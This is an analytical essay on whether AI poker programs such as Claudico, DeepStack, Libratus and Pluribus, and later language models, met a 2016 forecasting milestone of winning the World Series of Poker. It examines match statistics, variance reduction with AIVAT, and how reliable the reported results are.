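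Whether the result was significant also depended on when it was tested. *Human Pros Dominating Poker AI* (Crowe, 2015) reports that the professionals led by 626,892 chips after 42,100 hands. That is 14.9 big blinds per 100 hands, slightly more than two standard errors. If the match had stopped there, the organisers would probably have had to announce a significant win for the humans. The professionals then won at only 2.8 big blinds per 100 hands for the rest of the match. The number of hands should be set in advance, as it was here, because anyone free to stop when the score looks good will find significant results too often.

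Researchers later described the match very differently. Brown and Sandholm (2015), in *Claudico*, presented their program as the first to play "at a competitive level with the very best humans" in no-limit hold'em. Moravčík and colleagues, who were building a rival program, quoted a poker website that called the loss a "huge margin of victory" for the humans. The disagreement hardly matters to a forecaster. If the milestone is to beat the best humans, a program that loses by 9 big blinds per 100 hands hasn't met it, whether or not the loss is significant.

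Claudico's makers changed the program partway through the match, which would have mattered more if it had won. They removed some of its very large bets because they thought it was choosing the wrong hands to bluff with. Kim told Ganzfried afterwards that, by the players' own analysis, those bets had been making money for the program.

The chips had no cash value, and the organisers divided $100,000 among the four players by comparing their results with one another. Each player got $10,000, and the top three split the remaining $60,000 in proportion to their leads over the lowest scorer. Each player had a reason to win more chips, but the four would have collected the same total however badly they lost as a team.

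### Removing luck with AIVAT

More hands would have settled the question, but the professionals had already played for two weeks. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) described a way to learn more from each hand. The method, whose name stands for "action-informed value assessment tool", has four steps.

1. Before the match, the researchers fix a value function. This is a formula or program that estimates how much the poker program can expect to win from any situation in a hand.
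2. Whenever the dealer deals a card, they average the estimates over all the cards that could have come and subtract the estimate for the card that did come. They add the difference to the program's result. After a lucky card the difference is negative, so it takes away roughly what the luck was worth.
3. They do the same for the program's own choices. Good poker strategies are partly random, and the researchers can look up the probability with which their program bets, calls or folds. They don't know these probabilities for the human, so they leave the human's choices alone.
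4. They average over all the cards the program might have held. The opponent couldn't see those cards and would have acted the same way, so the researchers can calculate what the hand would have paid with each holding. They give more weight to the holdings with which the program was more likely to have played as it did.

A small example shows why the second step doesn't favour either side. Suppose the next card is equally likely to be good or bad for the program. The program really wins 8 big blinds on average after the good card and loses 4 after the bad one, so the situation is worth 2. The value function is somewhat wrong, estimating 6 and −4, which average to 1.

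| Card | Actual result | Estimate after the card | Correction (1 minus the estimate) | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | +8 | +6 | −5 | +3 |
| Bad | −4 | −4 | +5 | +1 |
| Average | +2 | +1 | 0 | +2 |

The corrected average is still 2, although the value function estimated it as 1. The corrections always average to zero because each is the difference between one estimate and the mean of all the estimates. A worse value function would remove less of the luck but would not shift the expected result. In this example, the gap between the two outcomes shrinks from 12 to 2. The standard deviation therefore falls to a sixth, and the number of hands needed, which is proportional to its square, falls to one thirty-sixth.

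The third step works the same way. Suppose the bad card comes, and the program bluffs a quarter of the time and otherwise doesn't bet. The value function gives −1 after a bluff and −5 after no bet, for a weighted average of −4. The researchers subtract 3 from the result if the program bluffed and add 1 if it didn't, so the average correction is ¼ × (−3) + ¾ × 1 = 0.

Burch and colleagues tried the method on a million hands of no-limit hold'em that a program played against a copy of itself. The standard deviation of a single hand fell from about 13 big blinds to 4, so a test would need roughly a tenth as many hands, or about 16,000 instead of 160,000 to detect an edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands. When the researchers corrected only for luck in the cards dealt, the standard deviation fell by just 18%. Most of the reduction therefore came from knowing the program's strategy, which is an advantage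 of testing a program rather than a person.

The method can give badly wrong results if researchers choose the value function after seeing the outcome. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, demonstrated this on 10,000 published hands from a match involving Pluribus, a six-player program. They fitted the value function to the same hands it was meant to correct. In one run, all fourteen players, human and machine, appeared to have won more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible when one player's gain is another's loss. Other runs produced overwhelming statistical evidence, some that Pluribus had won and some that it had lost. The mathematical guarantee holds only for a value function chosen beforehand, so a judge who receives a luck-adjusted result should ask when the researchers chose the value function.

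### DeepStack

DeepStack came from the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague. It uses a neural network to estimate what each possible pair of cards is worth in a given situation, so the network also works well as a value function for AIVAT. The researchers trained the network on randomly generated poker situations before any human played, and they told the players at registration that AIVAT scores would decide the prizes. These two steps avoided the problem that Kim and Sandholm later described.

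The International Federation of Poker recruited 33 self-described professional players from 17 countries. Each was supposed to play 3,000 hands online within four weeks, between 7 November and 12 December 2016. The three best players who finished won prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. Only 11 finished, one of them after the deadline, and the whole group played 44,852 hands.

DeepStack won 49.2 big blinds per 100 hands in chips, with a 95% margin of error of 22. After the AIVAT correction, the figure was 48.6, with a margin of 4. The uncorrected figure was more than four standard errors above zero, so the overall result was clear without the correction.

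AIVAT made a much bigger difference for individual players. Dmitry Lesnoy finished his 3,000 hands ahead by 8.7 big blinds per 100 hands, but with the luck removed, Moravčík and colleagues estimated that he had been losing 41 per 100. Three of the 11 finishers ended with more chips than they started with, but by the corrected estimates DeepStack beat all 11, ten of them by a statistically significant margin. The exception was Martin Sturc, the best performer, who lost an estimated 7 big blinds per 100 hands, with a margin of error of 12.

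DeepStack's win rate of 49 is so high that it raises doubts about how strong its opponents were. Professionals regard 5 as a sizable margin, and a player who folds every hand loses 75. DeepStack's opponents therefore lost about two thirds as fast as they would have by folding every hand.

Players who finished lost much less than those who gave up. The 11 finishers lost an average of 39 big blinds per 100 hands, with a median of 21. The 22 who dropped out had a combined loss rate of about 74, calculated from the published results for each player, which is about the same as folding every hand. Some may have left because they were losing badly. Others may never have tried very hard, since a player with no chance of finishing in the top three had no money at stake. The finishers' results are therefore a better guide to DeepStack's strength, and they still show that it played very well.

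Brown and Sandholm objected that these professionals were "not specialists" in the two-player no-limit game, and that nobody had shown DeepStack beating the best earlier programs head to head. The first objection is fair, because somebody who makes a living at full tables may have little practice against a single opponent. DeepStack's makers had published nine months earlier, so their paper contains no direct answer to this objection. They had, however, argued that head-to-head results are a poor way to judge programs that try to play a strategy no opponent can beat, and they offered a different test, described below.

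The match is strong evidence that DeepStack was better than the average professional who volunteered. It is weaker evidence of how DeepStack compared with the best players in the world, and a careful judge would not have used it to decide whether a milestone about them had been met.

### Libratus

In January 2017, Brown and Sandholm's new program, Libratus, played four specialists at the casino where Claudico had lost. Les and Kim returned, joined by Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. The match lasted 20 days and 120,000 hands, 50% more hands than in 2015. The organisers again used mirrored deals, with two of the humans playing in public and the other two in a separate room without phones. The prize pool was $200,000. Each player was guaranteed $20,000, and the remaining $120,000 was divided according to how far each finished ahead of the worst of the four.

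Libratus won by 1,766,250 chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. That comes to 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. Brown and Sandholm gave a p-value of 0.0002, the probability of so large a margin if neither side had an edge. This implies a standard error of about 4 big blinds per 100 hands. Poker players had not expected Libratus to win, and early odds in a betting market on the match were 4 to 1 against it.

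The p-value is calculated as if the hands were independent. Brown and Sandholm acknowledged that this is only approximately right, because both sides changed their play during the match. The humans studied the program's weaknesses together, and each night Libratus computed better responses to three of the bet sizes they had used most. But the margin is large enough to allow for this. Even if the dependence between hands halved the effective sample size, the result would still be about two and a half standard errors from zero.

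The results for individual players are much less certain. The table gives them for both matches, in big blinds per 100 hands.

| Player | Against Claudico (20,000 hands) | Against Libratus (30,000 hands) |
|---|---|---|
| Bjorn Li | +26 | did not play |
| Doug Polk | +11 | did not play |
| Dong Kim | +4 | −3 |
| Jason Les | −4 | −29 |
| Daniel McAulay | did not play | −9 |
| Jimmy Chou | did not play | −17 |

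Brown and Sandholm wrote that Libratus also beat each of the humans individually, and each of them did lose chips to it. But the standard error for one player is at least 8, so Kim's loss of 3 is well within the range of luck and McAulay's loss of 9 is not conclusive either. The evidence supports only the claim that Libratus beat the humans as a team.

The second match also lacked Li and Polk, the two players who had done best against Claudico. This seems a minor gap, since Kim had ranked between them on Polk's list and nothing in the results suggests that swapping two players would have reversed a loss of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. Libratus had also beaten Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 competition for poker programs, by 6.3 big blinds per 100 hands with a margin of error of 2.8, so it had the head-to-head result that DeepStack lacked.

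Libratus was changed each night, so its opponents faced a slightly different program each morning. The improvements also needed a supercomputer. A milestone that required a fixed program or limited running costs might have excluded its win. The 2016 poker milestone had neither condition, and human professionals also study between sessions, so it is reasonable to count the whole system, including the nightly changes, as the winner.

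### Beating people and being hard to exploit

Libratus showed that it was better than four strong players who had 20 days to find its weaknesses, but not that it had no serious weaknesses. Moravčík and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors to illustrate the difference. A player who chooses among the three options at random, with equal probability, is playing the equilibrium strategy. That player breaks even on average against an opponent who nearly always picks rock, so a match between them would suggest that they are equally good. Yet no one can beat the random player on average, while anyone who notices the opponent's habit can win almost every round by picking paper.

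Researchers can't calculate how much the best possible opponent would win against a no-limit hold'em program, but they can find a lower bound. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a test called local best response. The tester has access to the program's strategy, so it knows how likely the program is to take each action with each pair of cards. As the hand goes on, the tester uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each of the 1,326 pairs the program could hold. It then picks the action with the highest expected winnings, assuming for simplicity that nobody will bet again after the program responds. Since the tester plays by the rules, the best possible opponent must win at least as much on average as the tester does.

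The best programs of the time did very badly. The table, from Moravčík and colleagues, shows the most the tester won from each program under several settings, converted to big blinds per 100 hands.

| Strategy | Won by local best response |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2014) | 468 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 402 |
| Act1 (2016) | 330 |
| Folding every hand | 75 |
| DeepStack | nothing (the tester lost at least 38) |

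Slumbot and Act1 had finished second and third in the 2016 competition for poker programs, where they lost by less than 2 big blinds per 100 hands on average to the other leading programs. Both would have lost more to an opponent who knew their strategies than they would have by folding every hand. Act1 was less exploitable than Slumbot, although Slumbot had beaten it in the competition.

Much of the weakness came from how these programs simplified the game. They solved a smaller version of poker that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes, then rounded whatever happened at the table to the nearest case. Claudico used the same approach. Ganzfried describes a hand in which a human raised by slightly less than the smallest raise in Claudico's simplified game. The program had about a 3% chance of treating this as a call, and did so. From then on it misjudged the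 size of the pot, and it later folded a strong hand after putting in about three quarters of its chips. Polk regarded such errors as Claudico's biggest weakness.

Even so, the professionals won only 9 big blinds per 100 hands from Claudico. People can't see a program's probabilities, so they must discover its mistakes by playing. A program can therefore be extremely exploitable in principle and still lose fairly slowly to the best humans, or even beat most of them.

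DeepStack's result seems to partly answer the complaint about its opponents, since a program that no opponent could exploit wouldn't lose to specialists on average either. But local best response gives only a lower limit on how exploitable a strategy is, so its failure to win doesn't prove that the strategy is sound. Lisý and Bowling found this when they tested a program that distinguished every hand but considered only a few bet sizes. Using the same few sizes, local best response lost 54 big blinds per 100 hands, while a true best response restricted to them would have won 9. When local best response could choose from 56 actions late in the hand, it won 240. Moravčík and colleagues tried several sets of bets against DeepStack and failed with all of them, which is encouraging, though they accepted that this did not prove the program flawless.

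Brown and Sandholm published exploitability figures only for versions of poker small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly. In one version, an opponent could win 147 big blinds per 100 hands from a program that rounded unfamiliar bets to the nearest size it knew. With Libratus's method of computing a new response to each such bet, the figure dropped to 12. This suggests that Libratus had largely fixed Claudico's weakness, but it doesn't give a bound for the full game like the one for Cepheus.

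The poker milestone requires a program that can win against people, so a judge doesn't need to show that the program is unexploitable. But exploitability affects how long the verdict is likely to hold. A program that entered the World Series every summer would meet opponents who had studied its earlier hands, and in Go people learned to beat programs that had seemed far stronger than any human.

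## Pluribus and six-player poker

A player in the Main Event usually faces several opponents at once, and the theory behind two-player programs such as Libratus helps much less in that setting. In 2019, Brown and Sandholm presented Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. Zhang and colleagues treated the poker milestone as met because of Pluribus's results, so whether it was met depends largely on how good those results are.

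### Why a third player changes the problem

With a third player, an equilibrium strategy is no longer guaranteed to at least break even on average. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails. If one choice differs from the other two, the player who made it collects a dollar from each of the others. If all three match, nobody pays. When everyone chooses at random with equal probability, they all break even on average, and the three are in equilibrium because nobody can gain by changing strategy alone.

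If Ann always chooses heads, Bob always chooses tails, and Carol keeps choosing at random, Carol matches one of them every time. The other is then the odd one out, so Carol loses a dollar in every round. Ann and Bob each gain 50 cents a round on average, even if they never agreed on a plan. This is also an equilibrium, because none of the three, including Carol, would do better by changing strategy alone.

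Brown and Sandholm point out two more difficulties. A game may have many equilibria, and if each player works out a different one, their strategies may not form an equilibrium together. Also, no one knows an efficient way to compute an equilibrium for three or more players in general. Brown and Sandholm therefore dropped equilibrium as the goal and aimed for a program that "empirically consistently defeats human opponents".

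Pluribus has to be judged on its match results because there is no mathematical bound to rely on, as there was for Cepheus in limit hold'em. The sample size therefore matters a great deal.

### How Pluribus works

Before playing against humans, Pluribus computed a strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint, by playing against copies of itself. Like earlier programs, it used a simplified version of the game. It considered between one and 14 bet sizes at each decision and treated some similar hands, such as a ten-high straight and a nine-high straight, as identical.

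The copies begin by playing at random. In each round of training, the program simulates a hand, reviews one player's decisions, and works out what the alternatives would have earned. Suppose the player called half the time and folded half the time in a spot where calling wins 4 big blinds on average and folding wins nothing. The mixture was worth 2, so calling would have been 2 better and folding 2 worse. The program adds these differences, called regrets, to a running total for each action, and in later rounds it favours the actions with the highest totals. It learns little from the first rounds because all the copies are playing badly, so early in training it weights each round by its number, making round 100 count a hundred times as much as round 1.

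In a two-player game, the average of the strategies produced this way approaches an equilibrium. Nobody has proved anything as strong for six players.

During a hand, Pluribus normally follows the blueprint only in the first of the four betting rounds. After that, or when somebody makes an unusual bet early on, it searches for a better strategy for the situation. The search looks a few moves ahead and then assumes that each remaining player can continue in four ways: by following the blueprint, or by following a version of it biased towards folding, calling or raising. Assigning a fixed value to each position where the search stops, as a chess program can, would make its play predictable, because the value of a poker situation depends on how opponents respond to the searcher's own strategy. Pluribus also works out what it would do with every pair of cards it could be holding before acting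 on the pair it has, so that its bets don't reveal its cards.

Pluribus's blueprint took eight days to compute on one 64-core server, which Brown and Sandholm priced at about $144 of rented computing. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019), Libratus had needed around 15 million core-hours to develop its strategies, while Pluribus needed 12,400. At the table, Pluribus ran on two processors and took about 20 seconds a hand when playing copies of itself, so a limit on running costs would hardly have excluded it. Pluribus also kept the same strategy throughout, so all its hands are evidence about one program, whereas Libratus changed every night.

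### One program against five professionals

In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five humans at a time. The organisers chose the five by availability from a pool of 13 professionals, each of whom had won at least $1 million at poker. The pool included Greg Merson, the 2012 Main Event champion, and Linus Loeliger, whom many regard as the world's best player of six-player cash games, according to Facebook AI (2019).

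The pool also included all four professionals who had lost to Libratus, who were specialists in two-player poker. Brown and Sandholm had objected that DeepStack's opponents specialised in a different form of the game, and the same objection applies to part of their own pool. It is hard to say how large a part, because Brown and Sandholm published the individual results under aliases.

The players competed online, usually at four tables at once, with no time limit. They didn't know one another's identities, but they knew which player was Pluribus. For pay, Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, give the formula

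pay per hand = $(1 + 0.005*X*)

where *X* is the player's luck-adjusted win rate in thousandths of a big blind per hand, capped at 120 in either direction. A player therefore earned between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand. Within those caps, each big blind won was worth $5, as in a cash game with a $5 big blind, which is a fairly small game for people who have won millions. As in the earlier matches, the humans shared a fixed sum ($50,000) however well the program did.

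After adjusting for luck with AIVAT, Brown and Sandholm estimated that Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. In actual chips it lost. Kim and Sandholm give the unadjusted result, along with two attempts to remove the luck of the cards using only the published hands:

| Method | Pluribus's win rate, big blinds per 100 hands | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Chips won or lost | −7.0 | 8.8 |
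| Card luck removed, older method | −9.8 | 8.5 |
| Card luck removed, newer method | −2.2 | 7.5 |
| AIVAT, using Pluribus's own probabilities | +4.8 | 2.5 |

Pluribus, which supposedly settled the poker milestone, finished its main test about 700 big blinds behind before any adjustment for luck. That loss is less than one standard error from zero. Its 95% range, about −24 to +10 big blinds per 100 hands, is compatible with Pluribus being much worse than the professionals or much better. If the AIVAT estimate is about right, Pluribus was unlucky by about 12 big blinds per 100 hands. Luck that bad should occur in about one in 12 matches of this length, assuming the adjustment removes luck efficiently.

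The adjusted figure is the better evidence, but outsiders can't check it because Brown and Sandholm didn't release the action probabilities that AIVAT needs. They also withheld the code, because people play poker for money and could misuse it. Kim and Sandholm write that the original results were correct and that they know of no published use of AIVAT where anyone chose the value function after seeing the data. Sandholm helped build Pluribus, though, so their statement is not an independent check. Without AIVAT, reaching the same standard error would have taken about 124,000 hands, or five months at the experiment's pace.

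Even the adjusted result is closer than the announcements suggested. Facebook AI wrote that Pluribus "won decisively", but Brown and Sandholm reported a p-value of 0.028 from a one-tailed test, which counts only luck in the program's favour. A two-tailed test, which counts luck in either direction, doubles this to 0.056. Carnegie Mellon called Claudico's 2015 loss a tie at a similar level of significance, so by that standard Pluribus tied too. A one-tailed test is reasonable when the only question is whether the program is better, but the same rule should apply when the humans are ahead.

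The players also continued for 13 hands beyond the agreed 10,000. Brown and Sandholm rightly left these out of the analysis, but reported that including them would have raised the win rate to 5.1. If the standard error is unchanged, that gives a one-tailed p-value of 0.021, the figure in Facebook AI's announcement, so the company probably counted the extra hands. Including them would also have made the result significant on a two-tailed test, so the verdict is fragile.

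A positive win rate at a six-player table means that Pluribus did better than the average of the other players, but any one of them may have done better than Pluribus. The participant who played the most hands, 9,121, finished ahead by 14.2 big blinds per 100 hands after a milder luck adjustment, with a standard error of 8.6. That result is too uncertain to show that this player outperformed Pluribus, but it doesn't rule that out.

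### One professional against five copies

The other experiment compared Pluribus with individual players more directly. Darren Elias, who holds four World Poker Tour titles, and Chris Ferguson, the 2000 Main Event champion, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program. The copies couldn't collude against the human the way copies in a tournament might, because each played a fixed strategy and had no information about who else was at the table.

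To remove more of the luck, Brown and Sandholm replayed every hand with another copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and subtracted the copy's result from the human's. When six copies play each other, each breaks even on average, so the subtraction favours neither side. Loeliger took the same test after Brown and Sandholm had submitted the final version of the paper. The p-values are one-tailed, and Loeliger's is calculated from the published figures.

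| Player | Loss, big blinds per 100 hands | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darren Elias | 4.0 | 2.2 | 0.033 |
| Chris Ferguson | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.107 |
| Linus Loeliger | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.31 |

Elias and Ferguson together lost 3.3 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5 and a p-value of 0.014. Each received $2,000 for taking part, and Ferguson earned another $2,000 for losing less. Brown and Sandholm suggest that luck, skill or his habit of folding in unfamiliar situations might explain his smaller loss.

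This experiment partly answers the complaint that Pluribus won by only two standard errors. Combining the results against Elias and Ferguson with those of the main experiment gives a win of about 2.9 standard errors. A program with no edge would do at least that well only about once in 500 attempts, so Pluribus was very likely better than the typical professional in these tests.

It is much less clear whether Pluribus was better than the best players. It roughly tied with Loeliger, the strongest available opponent in this form of poker. The 95% range for Loeliger's true result runs from a loss of 2.5 big blinds per 100 hands to a gain of 1.5.

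The humans did not have a very good chance to find Pluribus's weaknesses. Facebook AI thought several days and thousands of hands gave them "ample time" to adapt. But seven of the 13 players in the main experiment played fewer than 2,600 hands, and the organisers asked everyone not to mention the experiment while it was running. Libratus's opponents, by contrast, had 20 days and could compare notes.

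### How prizes change correct play

In both experiments, every player began every hand with 10,000 chips, or 100 big blinds. Brown and Sandholm reset the chips so that they could treat each hand as a separate sample, which is good statistical practice. But it makes the experiments unlike the Main Event, where players are eliminated, stacks grow and shrink from hand to hand, and the amount of money a chip is worth changes.

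Suppose three players remain in a tournament, each with a third of the chips, and the prizes are $5 million, $3 million and $2 million. One player bets all their chips, another folds, and the last has to decide whether to call. If we ignore the blinds, a player in a cash game should call with any hand that wins at least half the time.

To find the right decision in the tournament, we have to convert chips into prize money. Players commonly use the Independent Chip Model for this. It takes each player's chance of finishing first to be their share of the chips, and then works out the chances for second place in the same way among the players who are left. For the player deciding whether to call, it gives these values:

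- **Fold:** all three still have equal stacks, so each can expect a third of the $10 million, or $3.33 million.
- **Call and win:** the caller has two thirds of the chips against one opponent, which is worth ⅔ × 5 + ⅓ × 3 = $4.33 million.
- **Call and lose:** the caller finishes third and gets $2 million.

If the caller wins with probability *p*, calling is worth 2 + 2.33*p* million dollars, which exceeds 3.33 million only when *p* is above 57%. The player who folded gains about $333,000 whoever wins the hand, because another player will finish third.

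The difference grows when another player is nearly out. If the two players in the hand have 145 chips each and the third has 10, the caller needs to win about 65% of the time to justify calling. A medium pair against an ace and a king wins about 55% of the time, so calling would be right in a cash game. In this situation, it would cost the caller roughly $300,000 on average.

Pluribus maximises chips, so it would get such decisions wrong if the aim were to earn as much money as possible. But the milestone is to win the World Series of Poker. In the example with equal stacks, the caller's chance of finishing first is one in three after folding, two in three after calling and winning, and zero after calling and losing. Calling is therefore right whenever the hand wins more than half the time, as in a cash game. A player who cares only about the title can mostly ignore the smaller prizes, and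 can even benefit when opponents fold too often because they are protecting those prizes, as the chip leader did in the simulations of the 2026 final table.

This weakens the objection that Pluribus played without a prize structure, but doesn't remove it, because in the model, all the players are equally good. A stronger player should sometimes turn down a slightly favourable gamble for all their chips, since they can expect to win chips more safely later. A program that treats every hand as a separate game doesn't take those later hands into account.

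### Tournament programs before and after Pluribus

Resetting the chips is a bigger problem for the 2019 version of the program. Its blueprint was for stacks of 100 big blinds, but tournament players often have far fewer late in the event. In principle this is cheap to fix, since twenty blueprints for different stack sizes would cost less than $3,000 at the price Brown and Sandholm gave. The players at a table usually have unequal stacks, so the blueprints wouldn't fit every situation, but small stacks allow fewer bets, which makes the game simpler.

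Researchers had worked on parts of the tournament problem by 2008. *The Dependent Chip Model (DCM)* (2021) cites Miltersen and Sørensen's near-optimal strategy for a two-player tournament (2007) and Ganzfried and Sandholm's approximate equilibrium for three players (2008). The three-player version only lets players bet everything or fold. That is close to correct play when stacks are small, so it covers some of the endgame but little of the earlier play.

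*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), published by a company that sells poker training, describes a more flexible program called GTO Wizard AI, which learned through self-play to handle any stack depth and bet size. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the 2018 champion among poker programs, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands (margin of error 4.1) over 150,000 hands. This is good evidence that changing stack depths are no longer a serious obstacle. However, the match had two players and measured chips rather than tournament results.

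Work on prizes has also continued. *The Dependent Chip Model* offers what its subtitle calls a "more realistic alternative" to the Independent Chip Model, which *Empirical Validation of the Independent Chip Model* (2025) tests empirically. *ICM Out! Better Tournament Strategy from Computed Continuations, vs. Solvers and LLMs* (2026) compares another way of computing tournament strategy with existing solvers and language models.

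These programs and methods supply most of what Pluribus lacked. But no program combining them seems to have publicly played many complete tournaments against people at full tables. Such a test would be very slow without a way to reduce the effect of luck on tournament results, as AIVAT does for individual hands.

### Has the milestone been met?

Brown, who built Pluribus with Sandholm, said in Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, "We're going to close the books on poker now." Sandholm told Carnegie Mellon that the program had "achieved superhuman performance at multiplayer poker", and Elias, a paid participant, said that it had beaten "some of the best players in the world". The editors of the journal *Science* also headed their summary of the paper "AI now masters six-player poker", and Zhang and colleagues, who had no part in the project, dropped poker from their survey. These judgements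 are about poker skill in general and don't establish whether a program could win the Main Event.

If "well enough to win" means having a real chance, the milestone was almost certainly feasible by July 2019. Most entrants are much weaker than the professionals Pluribus faced, and a program would have to play very badly with large or small stacks to lose that advantage. The remaining work was to compute strategies for other stack sizes and for tables of up to nine players. One of the best-resourced labs could surely have done that within a year, which is all the 2016 definition of feasible requires. The lack of live play doesn't matter much, because the milestone doesn't require a robot that can handle cards or read faces, and Pluribus did well without seeing its opponents.

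If the phrase has the stricter meaning of playing better than the best humans, the milestone remains unproven, for reasons that depend on the form of poker. In six-player cash games, Pluribus was probably better than most top professionals, but its near-tie with Loeliger leaves open whether it was better than all of them. Success in the Main Event depends more on beating amateurs, and Pluribus never played against any. Facebook AI pointed out that its win rate was higher than professionals usually expect against a mixture of professionals and amateurs, and *GTO Wizard Benchmark* puts the win rate of strong professionals at around 5 big blinds per 100 hands. Since amateurs make bigger mistakes, Pluribus would presumably have won more from them than from the professionals it played. But it didn't adjust to individual opponents, as a professional would, and nobody has published a comparison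 of Pluribus and professionals against the same amateurs.

The milestone is unmet under the 2019 survey's wording, "achieved and made public", both because programs are banned and because Pluribus as published couldn't have played a tournament properly. Zhang and colleagues were right that experts no longer had much to forecast about poker skill, but they slightly overstated the evidence if they meant that a program had shown it could win this tournament.

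The forecasts look very good on the easier reading. Brown and Sandholm published their results on 11 July 2019, a little over three years after the survey, and the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities group had put the even-odds date at three years. The combined forecast of 3.6 years was about half a year too late, and the date from the later reanalysis, the middle of 2021, was about two years too late. These forecasts were about when the milestone would be feasible, which must have been before publication, perhaps by a year or more, so if anything the researchers expected it slightly too late. The fixed-years group's answer of 70% within ten years is harder to assess, because a single success is consistent with a probability of either 70% or 95%.

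On the stricter reading, the same forecasts look overconfident. The fixed-probabilities group gave a 90% chance within five and a half years, or by about the end of 2021. The fixed-years group's ten-year period ended in mid-2026, and by then nobody had publicly shown that a program would be the favourite in the Main Event.

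## General language models at poker

Pluribus can play only six-player hold'em. This doesn't disqualify it from the 2016 poker milestone, which requires only a certain standard of play. The Atari task on the same list ruled out game-specific knowledge, so the survey team could have excluded specialised programs from the poker milestone too, but chose not to.

Pluribus is much less informative for tracking general AI. It shows that researchers with years of experience in poker could reduce the game to a computation that fits on one server, which tells us little about whether AI can write essays or do laundry. A language model such as ChatGPT learns from a huge body of text and can attempt almost any task described in words. It isn't designed for poker, so if it plays well, it has probably picked up skills that are useful elsewhere, such as weighing odds and reasoning about what other people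 know. A list meant to track general capability therefore needs the same system to do many of its tasks, while any system that plays well enough can satisfy a forecast about poker alone.

### ChatGPT in 2025

The forecaster and poker player Nate Silver tested ChatGPT in 2025 and described the results in Silver Bulletin's *ChatGPT is shockingly bad at poker*. He asked OpenAI's o3 model to simulate and narrate one hand between eight invented players. One of them, a maths professor, paid another $625 to stay in with an ace and a two after three opponents had shown strength, which Silver considered one of the worst plays anyone could make. At the end, o3 gave the pot to two players who had lost. Deep Research, a slower ChatGPT feature, did better over eight hands but still miscounted chips and described a flush draw that didn't exist.

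This was a weak test of playing strength. There was no opponent and no score, and o3 had to deal the cards, keep the accounts, invent eight characters and choose their bets. When Silver asked only which of two hands won, o3 answered correctly. The test did show that o3 became unreliable when it had to do several things at once, as a poker player must.

In October 2025, o3 won a poker tournament against eight other language models. Max Pavlov, a developer, built the event, PokerBattle, and gave each model $100,000 in play money for a no-limit hold'em cash game with a $20 big blind, according to tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament*. Each model played 3,799 hands. o3 finished with a profit of $36,691, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with $33,641 and Grok with $28,796, according to *AI Poker Tournament Results*, SweetSoftPillow's copy of the organiser's results. Meta's Llama 4 lost all of its $100,000.

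The top three models won 48, 44 and 38 big blinds per 100 hands. Assuming a standard deviation of 100, the usual round figure, each result has a standard error of about 16, and the difference between two models has a standard error of about 23. The gap of 4 between o3 and Claude could therefore easily be due to luck. If the gap were real, confirming it would take about half a million hands per model, or nearly two years at the tournament's pace.

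o3's win rate of 48 big blinds per 100 hands was three standard errors above zero, but much of that money came from Llama. Llama lost about 132 big blinds per 100 hands, nearly eight times as fast as a player who folds every hand at a nine-player table. If the site kept no fee, the other eight models, including o3, won an average of 16 per 100 hands. o3 was therefore about 32 above the average of the eight, or two standard errors. The luckiest of eight equally good players would finish that far above the average roughly 15% of the time.

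The results show that Llama 4 played very badly, but they don't establish that o3 was the best. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* credited o3 with the most consistent play and reported that most of the models had trouble with bluffing, position and basic maths. Rocking Robots' *LLMs sit down at the poker table and show their limits* reported that the organisers also recorded the reasoning behind every decision. Those records are probably more useful than the ranking, because misreading a hand is a mistake whether or not the model wins it.

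### Language models against one another

Google DeepMind and the data science platform Kaggle held a larger event in February 2026. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced a three-day knockout tournament of two-player no-limit hold'em between the top eight models on a poker leaderboard, with commentators including Doug Polk, who had beaten Claudico. A knockout would produce a champion even if all eight models were equally good, each with a one-in-eight chance of winning. Game Arena's organisers seem to have understood this when they launched the platform with a chess event in 2025. According to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, they kept that event's exhibition bracket separate from the ranking, for which every pair of models played over a hundred matches.

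Other contests used more hands than PokerBattle. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, 17 models played 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables. GPT-5.2 received the highest rating, only marginally above two much cheaper models. If 20,000 is the total and the models shared the seats equally, each played about 11,800 hands. The gap between two models would then have to be about 26 big blinds per 100 hands to reach two standard errors, so a marginal lead is very weak evidence that GPT-5.2 plays better.

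*LLM Poker Arena* (Ohanian, 2026) had six models play each other in two-player matches of 1,000 hands, or 5,000 hands per model. GPT-5.2 won 143 big blinds per 100 hands. With the standard deviations used so far, this is at least seven standard errors above zero, so GPT-5.2 was clearly better than the average of the other five. But a strong player can win that much only against very bad opponents. The models had to buy more chips 368 times across the 15 matches.

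A ranking of models against one another can't show how close any of them is to the level the poker milestone requires. Measuring that takes at least one opponent of known strength.

*Poker Arena*, a 2026 benchmark, tests how memory affects language models' play. It gave seven models memory within a hand, through a session and across sessions, then tested the effect of changing it. The models played 50 sessions of 1,000 hands. Specialised programs often lack such memory, which could matter a great deal in the Main Event, where a player makes money by noticing what particular amateurs do wrong.

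### Language models against a strong program

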